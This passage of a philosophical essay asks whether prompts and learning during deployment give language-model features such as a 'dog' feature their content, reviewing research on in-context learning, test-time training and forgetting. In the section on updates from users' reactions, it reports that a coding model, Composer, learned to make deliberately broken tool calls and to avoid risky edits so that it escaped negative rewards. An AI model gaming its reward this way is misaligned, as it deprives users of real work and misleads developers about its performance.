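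Their theory of content requires a history of learning or selection, so they need adaptation to a prompt to count as learning. They argue that it does, because it is functionally equivalent to gradient descent, the method that changes the weights during training. If they are right, the boundary objection becomes stronger. Every conversation would contain its own learning period, and a fox in the user's second message could help fix what the dog feature D means in the third.

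### How attention can imitate a training step

Suppose a prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the number 3. A very simple learner predicts y by multiplying x by a single weight, w. Its squared error on the pairs is

L(w) = ½ Σ (y − wx)²

and the slope of this error is −Σ (y − wx)x. Gradient descent moves w in the direction that lowers the error, by the slope times a learning rate, η. If w starts at zero, one step gives

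w = η Σ yx

With η = 0.2, this is 0.2 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 2. The learner now doubles its input, so for an input of 3 it outputs 6.

An attention head can get the same answer without working out w. In *linear attention*, a simplified version of the attention most language models use, the head multiplies the new input by each earlier x to measure how well they match. It then weights each earlier answer by its match and adds up the results. Here that gives 0.2 × (3×1×2 + 3×2×4), which is also 6, because the head has only done the multiplications in a different order.

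In 2022, von Oswald and colleagues described weights that make linear attention do this. They also trained small transformers on regression problems of this kind and found that they behaved much like the networks constructed by hand. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite this work, along with a study of GPT models by Dai and colleagues, as their evidence for the equivalence.

But a single step from zero is not much like learning from mistakes, because the learner starts by answering 0 to everything. Its error on each pair is simply y, so the step just averages earlier answers, weighted by similarity. Later steps compare the learner's own predictions with the answers it was given, and the learner would stop changing if they matched. With η = 0.1, the first step takes w only to 1, which leaves errors of 1 and 2 on the two pairs. The next step uses these errors to move w to 1.5, and the one after that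 moves it to 1.75. A network with several layers could take one such step in each layer.

### Whether language models work this way

*No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that von Oswald and colleagues studied small models, usually with one layer, trained on toy regression problems. They didn't test models like GPT, but readers can easily take their results as a claim about such models.

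In a 2024 paper, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi pointed out that the earlier experiments had trained networks specifically to learn from examples in a prompt, whereas language models acquire this ability as a by-product of predicting text. The hand-made weights also look unlike those of real language models. When they compared prompting and gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, a model pretrained on ordinary text, the two processes changed the model's output probabilities in different ways and differed in their sensitivity to the order of the examples. In the calculation above, order makes no difference, because Σ yx is the same whichever pair comes first. The researchers concluded that the equivalence was still an open hypothesis.

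In the same year, Deutch and colleagues found a problem with some of the evidence for the resemblance, which came from scoring how similar a prompt's effects are to those of gradient descent. Untrained models got comparable scores, although they can't learn anything from a prompt.

Language models could still do something like gradient descent on some prompts, such as pairs of numbers, and use quite different methods on others, such as colour words. But Coelho Mollo and Millière's example uses colour words, and the evidence for gradient descent is strongest for pairs of numbers.

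### Writing a prompt as a change of weights

A more recent result seems to avoid these difficulties because it is exact and covers real transformers. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that a prompt has the same effect on a transformer's output as a certain change to its weights.

In a transformer, attention brings in information from earlier in the text and passes the result to a further layer, which begins by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, W. Suppose that without some piece of context this layer would receive the input a, and with the context it receives a + d. We can leave the input at a and change the weights instead:

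W(a + d) = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ/‖a‖²

To check this, multiply ΔW by a. Since aᵀa is ‖a‖², the result is Wd, which is exactly what the context added.

A unit that helps to turn on D might have weights of 3 for signs of a dog and −1 for signs of a fox. A description gives it the input (2, 1), so its output is 5. If a line mentioning a den in a hedge is added before the description and changes the input to (1, 3), the output falls to 0. The change in input, d, is (−1, 2) and Wd is −5, so the equivalent change in weights, ΔW, is −5 × (2, 1)/5, or (−2, −1). The new weights are (1, −2), which also give 0 with the old input of (2, 1).

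ΔW is the smallest weight change that would do this, and it doesn't affect the layer's response to inputs at right angles to a. Transformers also have *skip connections*, which add a layer's input to its output. Even with W changed, a skip connection would still carry the old input, (2, 1), past the layer. Dherin and colleagues therefore make a second correction, adding d to a constant that the layer adds at the end. In the example, this turns the (2, 1) carried past the layer into (1, 3). When both corrections were made at every layer of a ten-layer transformer, the altered network and the prompted one agreed to about one part in a million.

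The mathematics is right, but it has little to do with learning. Suppose the pointer of a kitchen scale moves 2 millimetres for every 100 grams. With 200 grams of onions on the scale, the pointer moves 4 millimetres, and with another 100 grams it moves 6. A looser spring that lets the pointer move 3 millimetres per 100 grams would give the same reading with only 200 grams. Adding onions is therefore equivalent to changing the spring, and the formula for ΔW gives the right spring, but nobody would say that the scale has learned anything. The identity holds for every change of input to anything that multiplies its input by fixed weights.

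Dherin and colleagues state that the result holds for any prompt, whether or not it contains examples of a task, and for any weights, including the random ones a network has before training. They also show that the successive weight changes, as the prompt gets longer, have the form of gradient descent steps. But they note that this form is a matter of algebra, since any sequence of changes is gradient descent on some suitably chosen loss.

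The change also differs from one input to the next. If the scale already has 400 grams on it and we add 100, the equivalent spring moves 2.5 millimetres per 100 grams, not 3. In the same way, the same context corresponds to a different ΔW for each token the model processes afterwards. Training produces one new set of weights that the model applies to every input, but generally no single weight change exactly reproduces a prompt's effect.

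Some of their experiments provide better evidence, because they could have turned out differently. They took a transformer trained on regression problems and gave it the same examples once in the prompt and once as fine-tuning data. Both methods reduced the error on new inputs in much the same way, and the weight changes pointed in similar directions. They also replaced attention with a recurrent network, an older design. Each further example changed the implied weights less and less with attention, as one would expect of a learner settling on an answer, but the changes never settled with the recurrent network. The identity holds for both designs, so it can't explain why only one of them looks like a learner. These networks were again trained on regression, so Shen and colleagues' doubts about language models still apply.

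Coelho Mollo and Millière's appeal to equivalence also fails for a philosophical reason. As Dherin and colleagues say, the hardware never carries out the weight change. Historical theories deny content to Swampman, even though his brain is functionally equivalent to one with years of learning behind it. Someone who accepts that verdict can't count a prompt as part of a model's history of learning just because the result is the same as if learning had occurred. They need the stronger claim that the model actually works through something like the steps that took w from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75, which is disputed for language models.

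### Familiar words in a new arrangement

We could leave gradient descent aside and look at whether a prompt changes a model's representations. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park and colleagues (2025) placed familiar words such as "apple" and "bird" at random on a square grid. They then took a random walk between neighbouring words and gave a language model the resulting list, without mentioning the grid. To predict the next word, the model had to pick up which words were neighbours.

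They looked at the activations for each word in Llama-3.1-8B, after layer 26 of 32. With a short prompt, the positions of the words in activation space reflected their ordinary meanings. As the prompt got longer, the words rearranged themselves rather suddenly, until their positions mirrored the grid. To measure this, the researchers used the *Dirichlet energy*, which is

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

where the sum covers every pair of neighbouring words and h stands for a word's activations. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. For a small example, take three words in a row, "apple", "lamp" and "dog", and suppose a single number represents each one, starting at 0, 5 and 1. The energy is 25 + 16 = 41.

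Although this looks like a strong case of new content from a prompt, since nothing in pretraining puts lamps between apples and dogs, a network could produce such an arrangement without inferring anything about the grid. Suppose attention only moves each word's value halfway toward the average value of the words that appear next to it. "Apple" becomes 2.5, "lamp" becomes 2.75 and "dog" becomes 3. The energy has fallen from 41 to 0.125, and the words are now in the order of the row. Llama may not do anything this simple, but the example shows that a map of the grid can appear among the activations even if the network never compares a guess about the grid with the evidence.

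It also shows a weakness of the energy as a measure, since squeezing all the words together lowers it too. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) therefore reports a second measure, which checks whether words far apart on the grid are also far apart in the activations. By both measures, models generally learned the arrangement as the prompt grew, although some learned certain arrangements early and then partly lost them.

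That study mainly tested whether models can use the new arrangement. In one condition, the model had to continue the walk immediately. In the other, several tokens of instructions came between the walk and the request for a valid next word. The models struggled to use what they had picked up, even when their activations reflected the grid. On nearly every theory of content, a state represents something only if it affects later processing in the right way, so a map of the grid that a researcher can read but the model mostly can't use is a poor candidate for a representation.

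Park and colleagues also tried words that already have an order, such as the days of the week. They linked the seven days in a new ring, joining days that aren't normally next to each other. The new ring appeared in the activations, but it didn't displace the usual order. If that is typical, a prompt adds a temporary role to a representation and leaves its older one intact.

### True at the start of a conversation, false at the end

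Lampinen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied a less artificial kind of prompt. They took directions in the activations that separate factual statements from non-factual ones, and tracked how representations moved along them during a conversation. Some information that a model represented as factual at the beginning was represented as non-factual by the end, and some changed the other way.

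Replaying a script written by a different model had similar effects, so the model didn't need to have written its own side of the conversation. A science-fiction story in the prompt, clearly presented as a story, had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the model may be taking on a role that the conversation suggests.

Suppose a user spends twenty messages getting a model to play a gamekeeper who insists that foxes are dogs. Over the conversation, "A fox is a dog" moves from the non-factual side of the direction to the factual side. We could say that the direction used to stand for truth and now stands for what the gamekeeper believes. Or we could say that it always stood for something like "what holds in the situation this text describes", and that only the situation changed.

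It is more natural to say that certain statements moved and the direction kept its content than that the direction reversed its meaning. They found that the changes mostly affected information relevant to the conversation, while generic information generally stayed where it was. If the direction had come to mean "false", the statement that Paris is in France would have switched sides along with the one about foxes.

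But they also found that adding the same direction to a model's activations could have very different effects at different points in a conversation. So the direction's role does change, at least in part. If present role alone fixes content, then content may shift from one message to the next, and two researchers who test a frozen model at different points in a conversation could disagree about what a direction means and both be right. On a historical theory, the direction has the same past throughout, unless the conversation is part of that past.

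### Learning a task or recognising one

There is a rival description of what prompts do, on which the weights already hold a great many possible tasks, and the prompt only helps the model select one. Xie and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2022. They treated the model as working out which of the tasks it knows best explains the prompt:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

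where the sum runs over the tasks.

This can explain the earlier case in which a user gives six examples with the labels "dog" and "fox" swapped. Suppose training has left the model with two possible tasks, labelling animals correctly and swapping the labels, and that it initially gives the first a probability of 99%. Suppose also that each task produces the expected label 90% of the time. Each swapped example then makes swapping nine times likelier relative to correct labelling. After two examples, correct labelling is still slightly more likely. After three, swapping is ahead by about 7 to 1, and after six by more than 5,000 to 1. The model's behaviour changes quickly and completely, but both tasks were already in the model before the conversation began.

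We might still call this learning. Someone who watches a card game and realises that the players are playing whist has learned which game it is, but if she already knew the rules of whist, she has not learned those. A LessWrong post on in-context learning draws much the same distinction between *task recognition* and *task learning*. A theory on which learning fixes content needs task learning, because recognising a task uses contents that the model already has.

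#### New tasks

Early evidence suggested that models use the examples in a prompt to recognise the task, then rely on what they learned in training. Min and colleagues found in 2022 that replacing the examples' correct labels with random ones hardly reduced the performance of a dozen models on many classification tasks. Wei and colleagues later found that this depends on model size. When all the labels in a prompt were reversed, small models mostly still gave the usual answers, whereas large models tended to follow the reversed labels.

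Following reversed labels isn't conclusive evidence of learning, since "do the opposite" may be a task the model already learned in pretraining. Raventós and colleagues ran a cleaner test in 2023 by controlling which regression problems, the kind of task von Oswald and colleagues also used, appeared in a transformer's pretraining. When pretraining included too few different problems, the transformer behaved as if every new prompt were one of those problems. Above a certain level of variety, it could solve new problems about as well as a standard statistical method.

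If a prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a network that has learned only the rules "multiply by 1" and "multiply by 4" will give an answer close to 3 for the input 3, because "multiply by 1" fits the pairs better. A network that can fit a new rule will answer 6. In that sense, some networks do learn from a prompt something that wasn't in their weights.

The regression networks' weights contain a method for fitting new rules. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) connects this with earlier research on *meta-learning*, in which slow training produces a network that can learn quickly, and the quick learning takes place entirely in the activations. This seems a fair description of the regression networks. It is harder to say how much of it applies to language models, because nobody can list all the tasks in their training data, and a task that looks new to us may closely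 resemble thousands of ones they were trained on.

#### Feedback

Novelty isn't enough to set a standard of correctness. Suppose someone swaps red and green in every example of a colour prompt, so that "red" comes with the numbers for green, "crimson" with those for a dark green, and so on. The prompt ends with "scarlet". Pretraining rewarded the model for continuing a text as it would have continued, and this one would continue with the numbers for a shade of green. By that standard, those numbers are correct, even though scarlet is a shade of red.

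When the examples are accurate, "give the numbers for this colour" and "carry on as the examples do" lead to the same answers, so nothing in the prompt determines which is the model's task. The user's intention, which leads us to assume it's the first, already has content, so using it to explain the model's content is open to the same objection as using a teacher's intention to explain what a pupil means. Training on feedback about truth might favour accuracy, but then the standard would come from the training rather than the prompt.

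A conversation can include feedback on something the model did, which a list of worked examples never does. If the model calls an animal a dog and the user replies that it was a fox, the model may be more careful with the next description. This is closer to the rat and its lever. However, the model processes the correction as more text, just as it would a correction in somebody else's conversation. If we gave the same exchange to a copy of the model that had never made the mistake, its next answer would have the same probabilities.

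#### Persistence

The most obvious difference between a prompt and training is that a prompt's effects end with the conversation, but this matters less than it seems. A man with severe amnesia may grasp the rules of a new game and play correctly for ten minutes before forgetting them, and it would be harsh to say he never learned them. Researchers can also make a prompt's effects last longer. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) describes earlier work by Hendel, Todd and their colleagues, who extracted a vector from a model's activations on a prompt with examples. Adding that vector to a run without the examples can make the model perform the task. Other methods turn context into a lasting change in the model's weights.

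For a stabilisation account, why a disposition lasts matters more than how long it lasts. The rat keeps pressing the lever because pressing it brought food. An example in a prompt, by contrast, keeps influencing the model's answers for as long as it stays in the text, whether those answers are good or bad. If one of the user's six examples is wrong, it stays in the prompt until somebody deletes it, however much trouble it causes.

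If language models did carry out several steps of gradient descent in successive layers, the process would be closer to selection, because later steps would respond to the errors that earlier steps left. But it would finish before the model wrote its next word, and would start again from the same weights for the word after that.

### New content without new learning

The model could follow the user's rule that "dog" includes foxes with or without a change in what D means. It might leave D unchanged, so that a clear description of a fox activates the fox feature as usual, and later layers turn "fox" into the word "dog". The prompt would then have changed only how the model uses a word. Or the earlier lines of the prompt might alter how the model processes the description, so that even a clear description of a fox activates D. Researchers could find out which by comparing how D responds to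 the same descriptions with and without the rule. The days-of-the-week example suggests that the older representation would largely survive.

Even if the second turns out to be true, we needn't conclude that the prompt was a learning period. Ruth Millikan has an account of how something entirely new can have a function. Imagine a chameleon on a surface unlike any that chameleons have sat on before, whose skin takes on a matching pattern that no chameleon has ever had. Natural selection favoured the mechanism that produces this pattern, though never the pattern itself. The mechanism's job is to match the skin to whatever is underneath, so the new pattern has the job of matching this surface, and if it doesn't match, something has gone wrong.

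Pretraining favoured mechanisms that adjust a model's activations to the text so far, because they lowered the loss. A temporary state produced by one of these mechanisms could get its content the way the chameleon's pattern gets its function. In Park and colleagues' experiment, the position of "lamp" would represent the word's place on the grid, and would be wrong if it put "lamp" beside the wrong words. In the user's conversation, D's firing on a clearly described fox could be correct under the user's rule while that rule is in force.

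This gives Coelho Mollo and Millière most of what they wanted, a temporary standard set by a prompt, without requiring prompting to be a kind of gradient descent. But the standard depends on the function it derives from. A mechanism that pretraining kept because it helps continue text will adapt just as readily to examples with the wrong colours, and will be working properly when it does. A prompt can set a standard of accuracy about colours or foxes only if some earlier training has already given the model the function of getting such facts right.

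## Can a model that keeps learning in use still be wrong?

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, which is one reason to doubt that the model learns anything from it. Some systems do change their weights while people use them. If such a system never stops learning, it can't be wrong on Dretske's original account, because every fox that activates the dog feature D helps determine what D represents.

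Dretske could say that the learning period ends just before each firing. If D had only ever fired on dogs, firing on a fox today would then be an error. But that firing then becomes part of the learning period, so firing on the next fox is correct, and the model can mistake each kind of animal for a dog only once. Fodor's counterfactual objection makes even that one mistake doubtful, because a fox would probably have set off D yesterday too, had one appeared.

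### How weights change during use

*Test-time training* updates a model's weights on the text it is processing. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) explain it in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* with a simplified model whose only input is the current token. The model predicts the second token from the first. The program compares this prediction with the actual second token and takes one step of gradient descent to lower the loss, as in pretraining. The model then predicts the third token from the second, using the new weights, which hold some information about the first.

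Suppose the model has just read "fox", and the only possible next words are "ran", with a probability of 0.8, and "barked", with 0.2. The next word is "barked", so the loss is 1.61. In the simplest case, each word has its own weight that sets its score after "fox". The slope of the loss for each weight is the probability the model gave that word minus the correct value, which is 1 for "barked" and 0 for "ran". The slope is therefore 0.8 for "ran" and −0.8 for "barked". With a learning rate of 1, the weight for "ran" falls by 0.8 and the weight for "barked" rises by the same amount. If "fox" appears again, the model will give "barked" a probability of about 0.55.

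The full system has three billion weights and updates some of those in its last few layers after roughly every thousand tokens. Fixed parts alongside the ones that change protect what the model learned in pretraining. Tandon and colleagues trained the starting weights so that the loss would be low after these updates, and the model begins each new text from those weights. When the model is writing, it trains on its own words once they fill a batch.

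Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, put the changing weights in a separate memory module. Each token changes the memory M according to how "surprising" it is, which they measure by the slope of the memory's own loss:

Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ × slope of the loss on token t

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

Here θ controls how much the new token matters, and η is the share of earlier surprise that carries over. If a surprising token changes the memory by 1 and η is 0.5, the next token still changes it by 0.5, even if it is entirely predictable. The full version also lets old material decay. *ATLAS* (2025), which presents a later module of this kind, uses the term "test time memorization", because what the memory has learned is typically cleared and does not carry over to a new text.

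Other systems write their own training data. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes one called SEAL, in which a model reads a passage and lists some of its implications. An inner loop fine-tunes the model on the passage and the list. The model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it again, and an outer loop trains it to write more useful lists, using a reward based on its accuracy. Fine-tuning on the passage alone gave 33.5% accuracy, barely better than no training. Adding the model's own lists raised accuracy to 39.7%, and two rounds of the outer loop raised it to 47.0%.

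The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November 2026 preprint in which Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues let a model with 27 billion weights edit some of them directly, with training tools switched off. The best edit raised the model's accuracy on new maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started again from the original weights. The newspaper found no independent replication.

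### What people actually use

Most of this is still research. Developers usually freeze a model's weights, evaluate it and then let people use it for months, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't train it, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes.

Computation and reliability are both obstacles to learning in use. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) estimates that a single training step on all of a model's weights, for a text of 100,000 tokens, takes as much computation as generating about 120,000 tokens. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, Gabe Goodhart, who works on AI at the company, says that people trust models partly because their weights don't change, and that a model that kept learning might behave differently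 for different users.

Some models in software for programmers do keep learning in use. Tab, a model in Cursor's code editor, suggests a programmer's next edit and learns from whether people accept its suggestions. Cursor reported needing 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new checkpoint and collect the data for the next step. The company also retrains Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes turning users' responses into rewards, adjusting all the weights, testing the result and releasing it, as often as every five hours. Datawizz (2026) announced a similar service for other companies' models, in which a customer-support worker's edit to a suggested reply becomes a preference and a reopened ticket counts as a bad outcome.

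Composer's weights are fixed between releases, so it is a quick succession of frozen models. This doesn't give Dretske the boundary he needs between learning and use, because ordinary use of one checkpoint at noon also produces training data for the checkpoint that replaces it in the evening.

Many products that seem to learn keep their weights fixed and store notes instead. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* distinguishes systems that save memories, systems that revise their own instructions and systems that update their weights. If a chatbot saves the note "this user calls foxes dogs" and adds it to later prompts, the adaptation lasts, but it still happens in context. Deleting the note removes the adaptation completely. A change to the weights can affect every conversation, and undoing it usually means restoring an old checkpoint.

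### Moving a prompt into the weights

The line between notes and weights is becoming easier to cross. Developers can keep the instructions for a task as text in the prompt or, as in *Skill-to-LoRA* (2026), turn them into a small set of added weights. A common way to do this is *context distillation*, which *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) defines as training a model to behave without a prompt as it would with one. One copy of the model sees the prompt and the other doesn't, and training reduces the difference between their predictions. A standard measure of the difference is

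Σ p ln(p/q)

where p is the probability that the copy with the prompt gives to a token, and q is the probability that the other copy gives it. Suppose the prompt contains the user's rule that "dog" includes foxes. Asked about a clearly described fox, the copy with the prompt gives "dog" 0.9 and "fox" 0.1, while the other gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The difference is about 1.15, and training moves it towards zero.

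If D then responds to the same descriptions and has the same effects as it did under the prompt, it has the same content according to a theory based on present role. A historical theory could treat the training as a new event in D's past, but it seems more reasonable to treat distillation like copying a file and let D keep whatever standard it had under the prompt. This training rewards only agreement with the other copy, so if that copy is wrong about foxes, the mistake is copied into the weights too.

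Newer methods don't need training on the particular text. In *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), a separate network reads a document and produces the added weights in one pass. *Internalizer* (2026) reports doing this for a model with 284 billion parameters. The model predicted the document's next token correctly 84.9% of the time when it was given the correct preceding tokens but didn't have the document in its prompt. That was about 22 percentage points higher than without the added weights.

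Here a lasting change to the weights involves no more trial and error than reading a prompt does, so Millikan's chameleon is a better comparison than the rat with its lever. Training gave the separate network the function of producing weights that fit whatever document it reads, so the weights it produces for a new document have the function of fitting that document. We therefore can't tell much about whether a change fixes content from whether it is in the weights or the activations. We need to know what produced the change and why the system has a mechanism that produces such changes.

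However, moving information into the weights often changes how well a model can use it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. Models that saw only the same statement in two formats could often repeat the fact but not use it, for instance to work out that a Zorvathine container would melt if someone filled it with liquid nitrogen. Their scores were 26 to 28 percentage points lower when graders required a correct answer to the question than when graders also accepted a statement of the fact. Training on 24 varied examples reduced the gap to three or four points. So a fact that moves from the prompt to the weights may lose some of its role, and on a theory that bases content on present role, that could affect the content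 of the states involved.

### A mistake can be part of learning

When a child calls a fox a dog and her father corrects her, she learns because she made a mistake. The mistake affects how she uses the word "dog" later, but it doesn't make foxes part of what the word means. The same could be true of a model that learns from feedback.

Suppose a model keeps learning from scores while people use it to name animals. In one week, D fires on 900 dogs and 100 foxes, and the model answers "dog" every time. It scores 1 for each dog and 0 for each fox, so its average score is 0.9. If training weights each answer by its score minus the average, each answer about a dog gets a weight of +0.1 and each answer about a fox gets −0.9.

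Under Dretske's original rule, all 1,000 firings count equally, so D means dog-or-fox. On the stabilisation account, D's meaning depends on why its influence on the answer lasted, and D succeeded only with dogs. The fox descriptions also changed the weights, but they made "dog" a less likely answer to similar descriptions. D can therefore continue to mean dog, and be wrong about foxes, for as long as the learning continues.

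The account still applies if the model never gets better at telling the animals apart, because D would keep firing on foxes and the model would keep getting low scores for it. This avoids Cummins's worry that creatures seem to learn to identify things without ever becoming perfect at it, since the account doesn't require D to become a perfect indicator.

Learning during use may also give a model's states content. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) attributes to Shea the view that the states of a system with no past, such as Swampman, can gain content once the system learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. If so, an accidental copy of a language model could gain content by continuing to learn, but might never have any if its weights were frozen.

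Feedback usually arrives late. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer gets a user's response within about an hour of suggesting an edit. Suppose D fires on a fox at ten o'clock and the user corrects the model at eleven. If all of D's earlier successes were with dogs, the firing was already an error at ten, and the correction just stops this fox from becoming one of the successes. If D were so new that it had no successes yet, there might be no fact about whether it was wrong at ten.

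All of this depends on the training treating failures as failures, and some kinds of update do so much more reliably than others.

#### Updates that only predict text

On Goldstein and Levinstein's view, weights have the function of reducing the loss, so a bad prediction is a failure even if no person ever sees it. Suppose a model that uses test-time training reads about a reddish animal trotting out of a hedge. D fires and makes "dog" likely, but the next sentence begins "The fox stopped to listen". This text produces a high loss, and the resulting update corrects the mistake by reducing D's effect on the model's predictions after similar descriptions.

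But if the writer never names the animal, the mistake isn't corrected, and if the writer calls it a dog, the update makes the mistake more likely. The worst case is a model that trains on its own output. If it writes "The dog stopped to listen" and then trains on that sentence, its mistake becomes evidence that "dog" was right. Tandon and colleagues' system still has a standard outside the model's own words, because they chose the starting weights for how well the updates helped predict other people's text. An update that makes the model worse at predicting such text is a failure of the updating mechanism, though the model can't detect it at the time.

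SEAL's inner loop has a similar weakness. If the model reads a passage about foxes and lists "foxes are a breed of dog" as an implication, fine-tuning puts this into the weights just as it would a true statement. The outer loop can catch the mistake, because a list that leads to wrong answers earns a lower reward. But it needs questions and correct answers for every passage, which Zweiger and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Without them, a model could keep writing false implications and learning them.

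#### Updates from users' reactions

Users, like raters, can correct a model only when they know better. Suppose 60% of the people who read a vague description of a fox think the animal is a dog, and everyone approves of the answer they believe. "Dog" gets an average approval of 0.6 and "fox" gets 0.4, so each round of updates makes "dog" more likely. If 60% recognise the fox, the updates make "fox" more likely instead. A model that learns from approval therefore learns the mistakes that most users share. As approved "dog" answers about foxes accumulate, they become part of the reason D keeps its role, and D's content may gradually widen to include foxes.

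A developer can also fail to penalise a mistake that users would recognise. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases with Composer, which often has to call tools, for instance to read a file. At first, they discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer began to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. It also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because there was no penalty for code it hadn't written.

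The developers noticed both habits and changed the rewards. Under the original scoring, though, the broken calls avoided a penalty, which is what had kept them in place. To count them as failures even then, we have to include the developers in the process and say that they keep a scoring method only if it produces a model useful to programmers. That is plausible here, since they did change the scoring, but less plausible for a mistake that nobody notices.

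#### Updates from checked outcomes

The model can most clearly be wrong when its answers are checked against something other than what users believe. Suppose the nature reserve has cameras, and after the model answers, a photograph shows which animal it was. "Dog" then scores 0 for every photographed fox, even if every visitor would have said "dog". D can therefore be wrong about foxes indefinitely without its content widening to include them.

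The cameras needn't catch every fox. If they photograph only 20 out of 100, the other 80 answers get no score, so they add no successes with foxes. Leaving an answer unchecked does less harm than approving a wrong one, although Composer's broken tool calls show that a habit can spread just because it isn't penalized.

Real products often combine several kinds of feedback. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code. Whether an edit stays depends partly on whether the code works, as well as on whether the user likes it. They also test each new checkpoint before release and hold it back if it does significantly worse. If a naming model had to pass similar tests with clear descriptions of foxes, a checkpoint that had learned its users' mistake too thoroughly would fail and not replace the old one.

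### Whether earlier content survives

Feedback can't preserve D's content if the updates destroy D. Neural networks that learn new material often lose what they learned before, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. As SEAL trained on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell. O'Neill and colleagues trained a model on twenty facts in turn, then tested it on the first nineteen. It answered 46% of the questions correctly if each round of training had used varied examples, but only 1% if each round had repeated a single statement.

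A model that answers wrongly may still have the information. O'Neill and colleagues also tracked the log probability that the model gave to a plain statement of each fact. After the last round, models trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact in 54 cases, compared with three for models trained on varied examples. In the median of those 54 cases, the statement's log probability still had 69% of the increase it had gained when the model learned the fact.

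Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found a similar difference between what a model does and what it represents. They pretrained small transformers on an artificial language in which each symbol had several equivalent expressions, rather like synonyms. They then fine-tuned the models on text that used only some of these expressions, such as three out of six. The models soon stopped producing the others, but still treated them as equivalent when they appeared in the input, and lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training. A model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one showed a similar pattern.

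The models stopped using the old expressions after a time proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while their representations changed after a time proportional to 1/η². Dividing the learning rate by ten would therefore make the first change take ten times as long and the second a hundred times as long. Luo and colleagues attribute the slower change to noise that accumulates over many updates. In their experiments, pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented this change.

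The cause of the change matters for content. Suppose a model trains for a long time on text that never uses the word "hound", and D slowly stops responding to that word. If noise is the cause, the change didn't happen because it helped the model succeed. On the stabilisation account, D therefore still means "dog" and has become worse at detecting some dogs, rather than coming to mean "dog, but not one described as a hound". On a theory that bases content on present role, D's content may have changed.

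How much a model drifts also depends on which weights the updates can change. In *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, Wu (2026) trained a model on seven tasks in a row. When the updates affected only a separate memory table, the model's activations on general mathematical text changed by about 25% after the first task and then stayed near that level. When they affected one set of added weights that all the tasks shared, the change kept growing and reached 97%. Drift on the inputs of the tasks the model had learned predicted forgetting much better (with a rank correlation of 0.85) than drift on general text, which was a poor predictor. To find out whether D has survived, we should therefore look at how the model processes descriptions of animals, not at its average drift.

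Even large drift needn't change what D means. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) models forgetting as the rotation and scaling of features. If D rotates and the later layers adjust to match, D keeps its role, as in the model whose activations an engineer renumbered. If they don't adjust, D may still respond to dogs but no longer make "leash" likely, and so lose the effects that gave it a function.

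Developers could try to prevent this by holding old representations in place. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (Si and Qin, 2026) studied networks that learned a series of image-classification or cognitive tasks. The broad organisation of the image classes persisted even while the networks' internal codes drifted, but anchoring an old representation made the network worse at learning later tasks. A model that has to keep learning may do better if D can move, provided that the later layers move with it.
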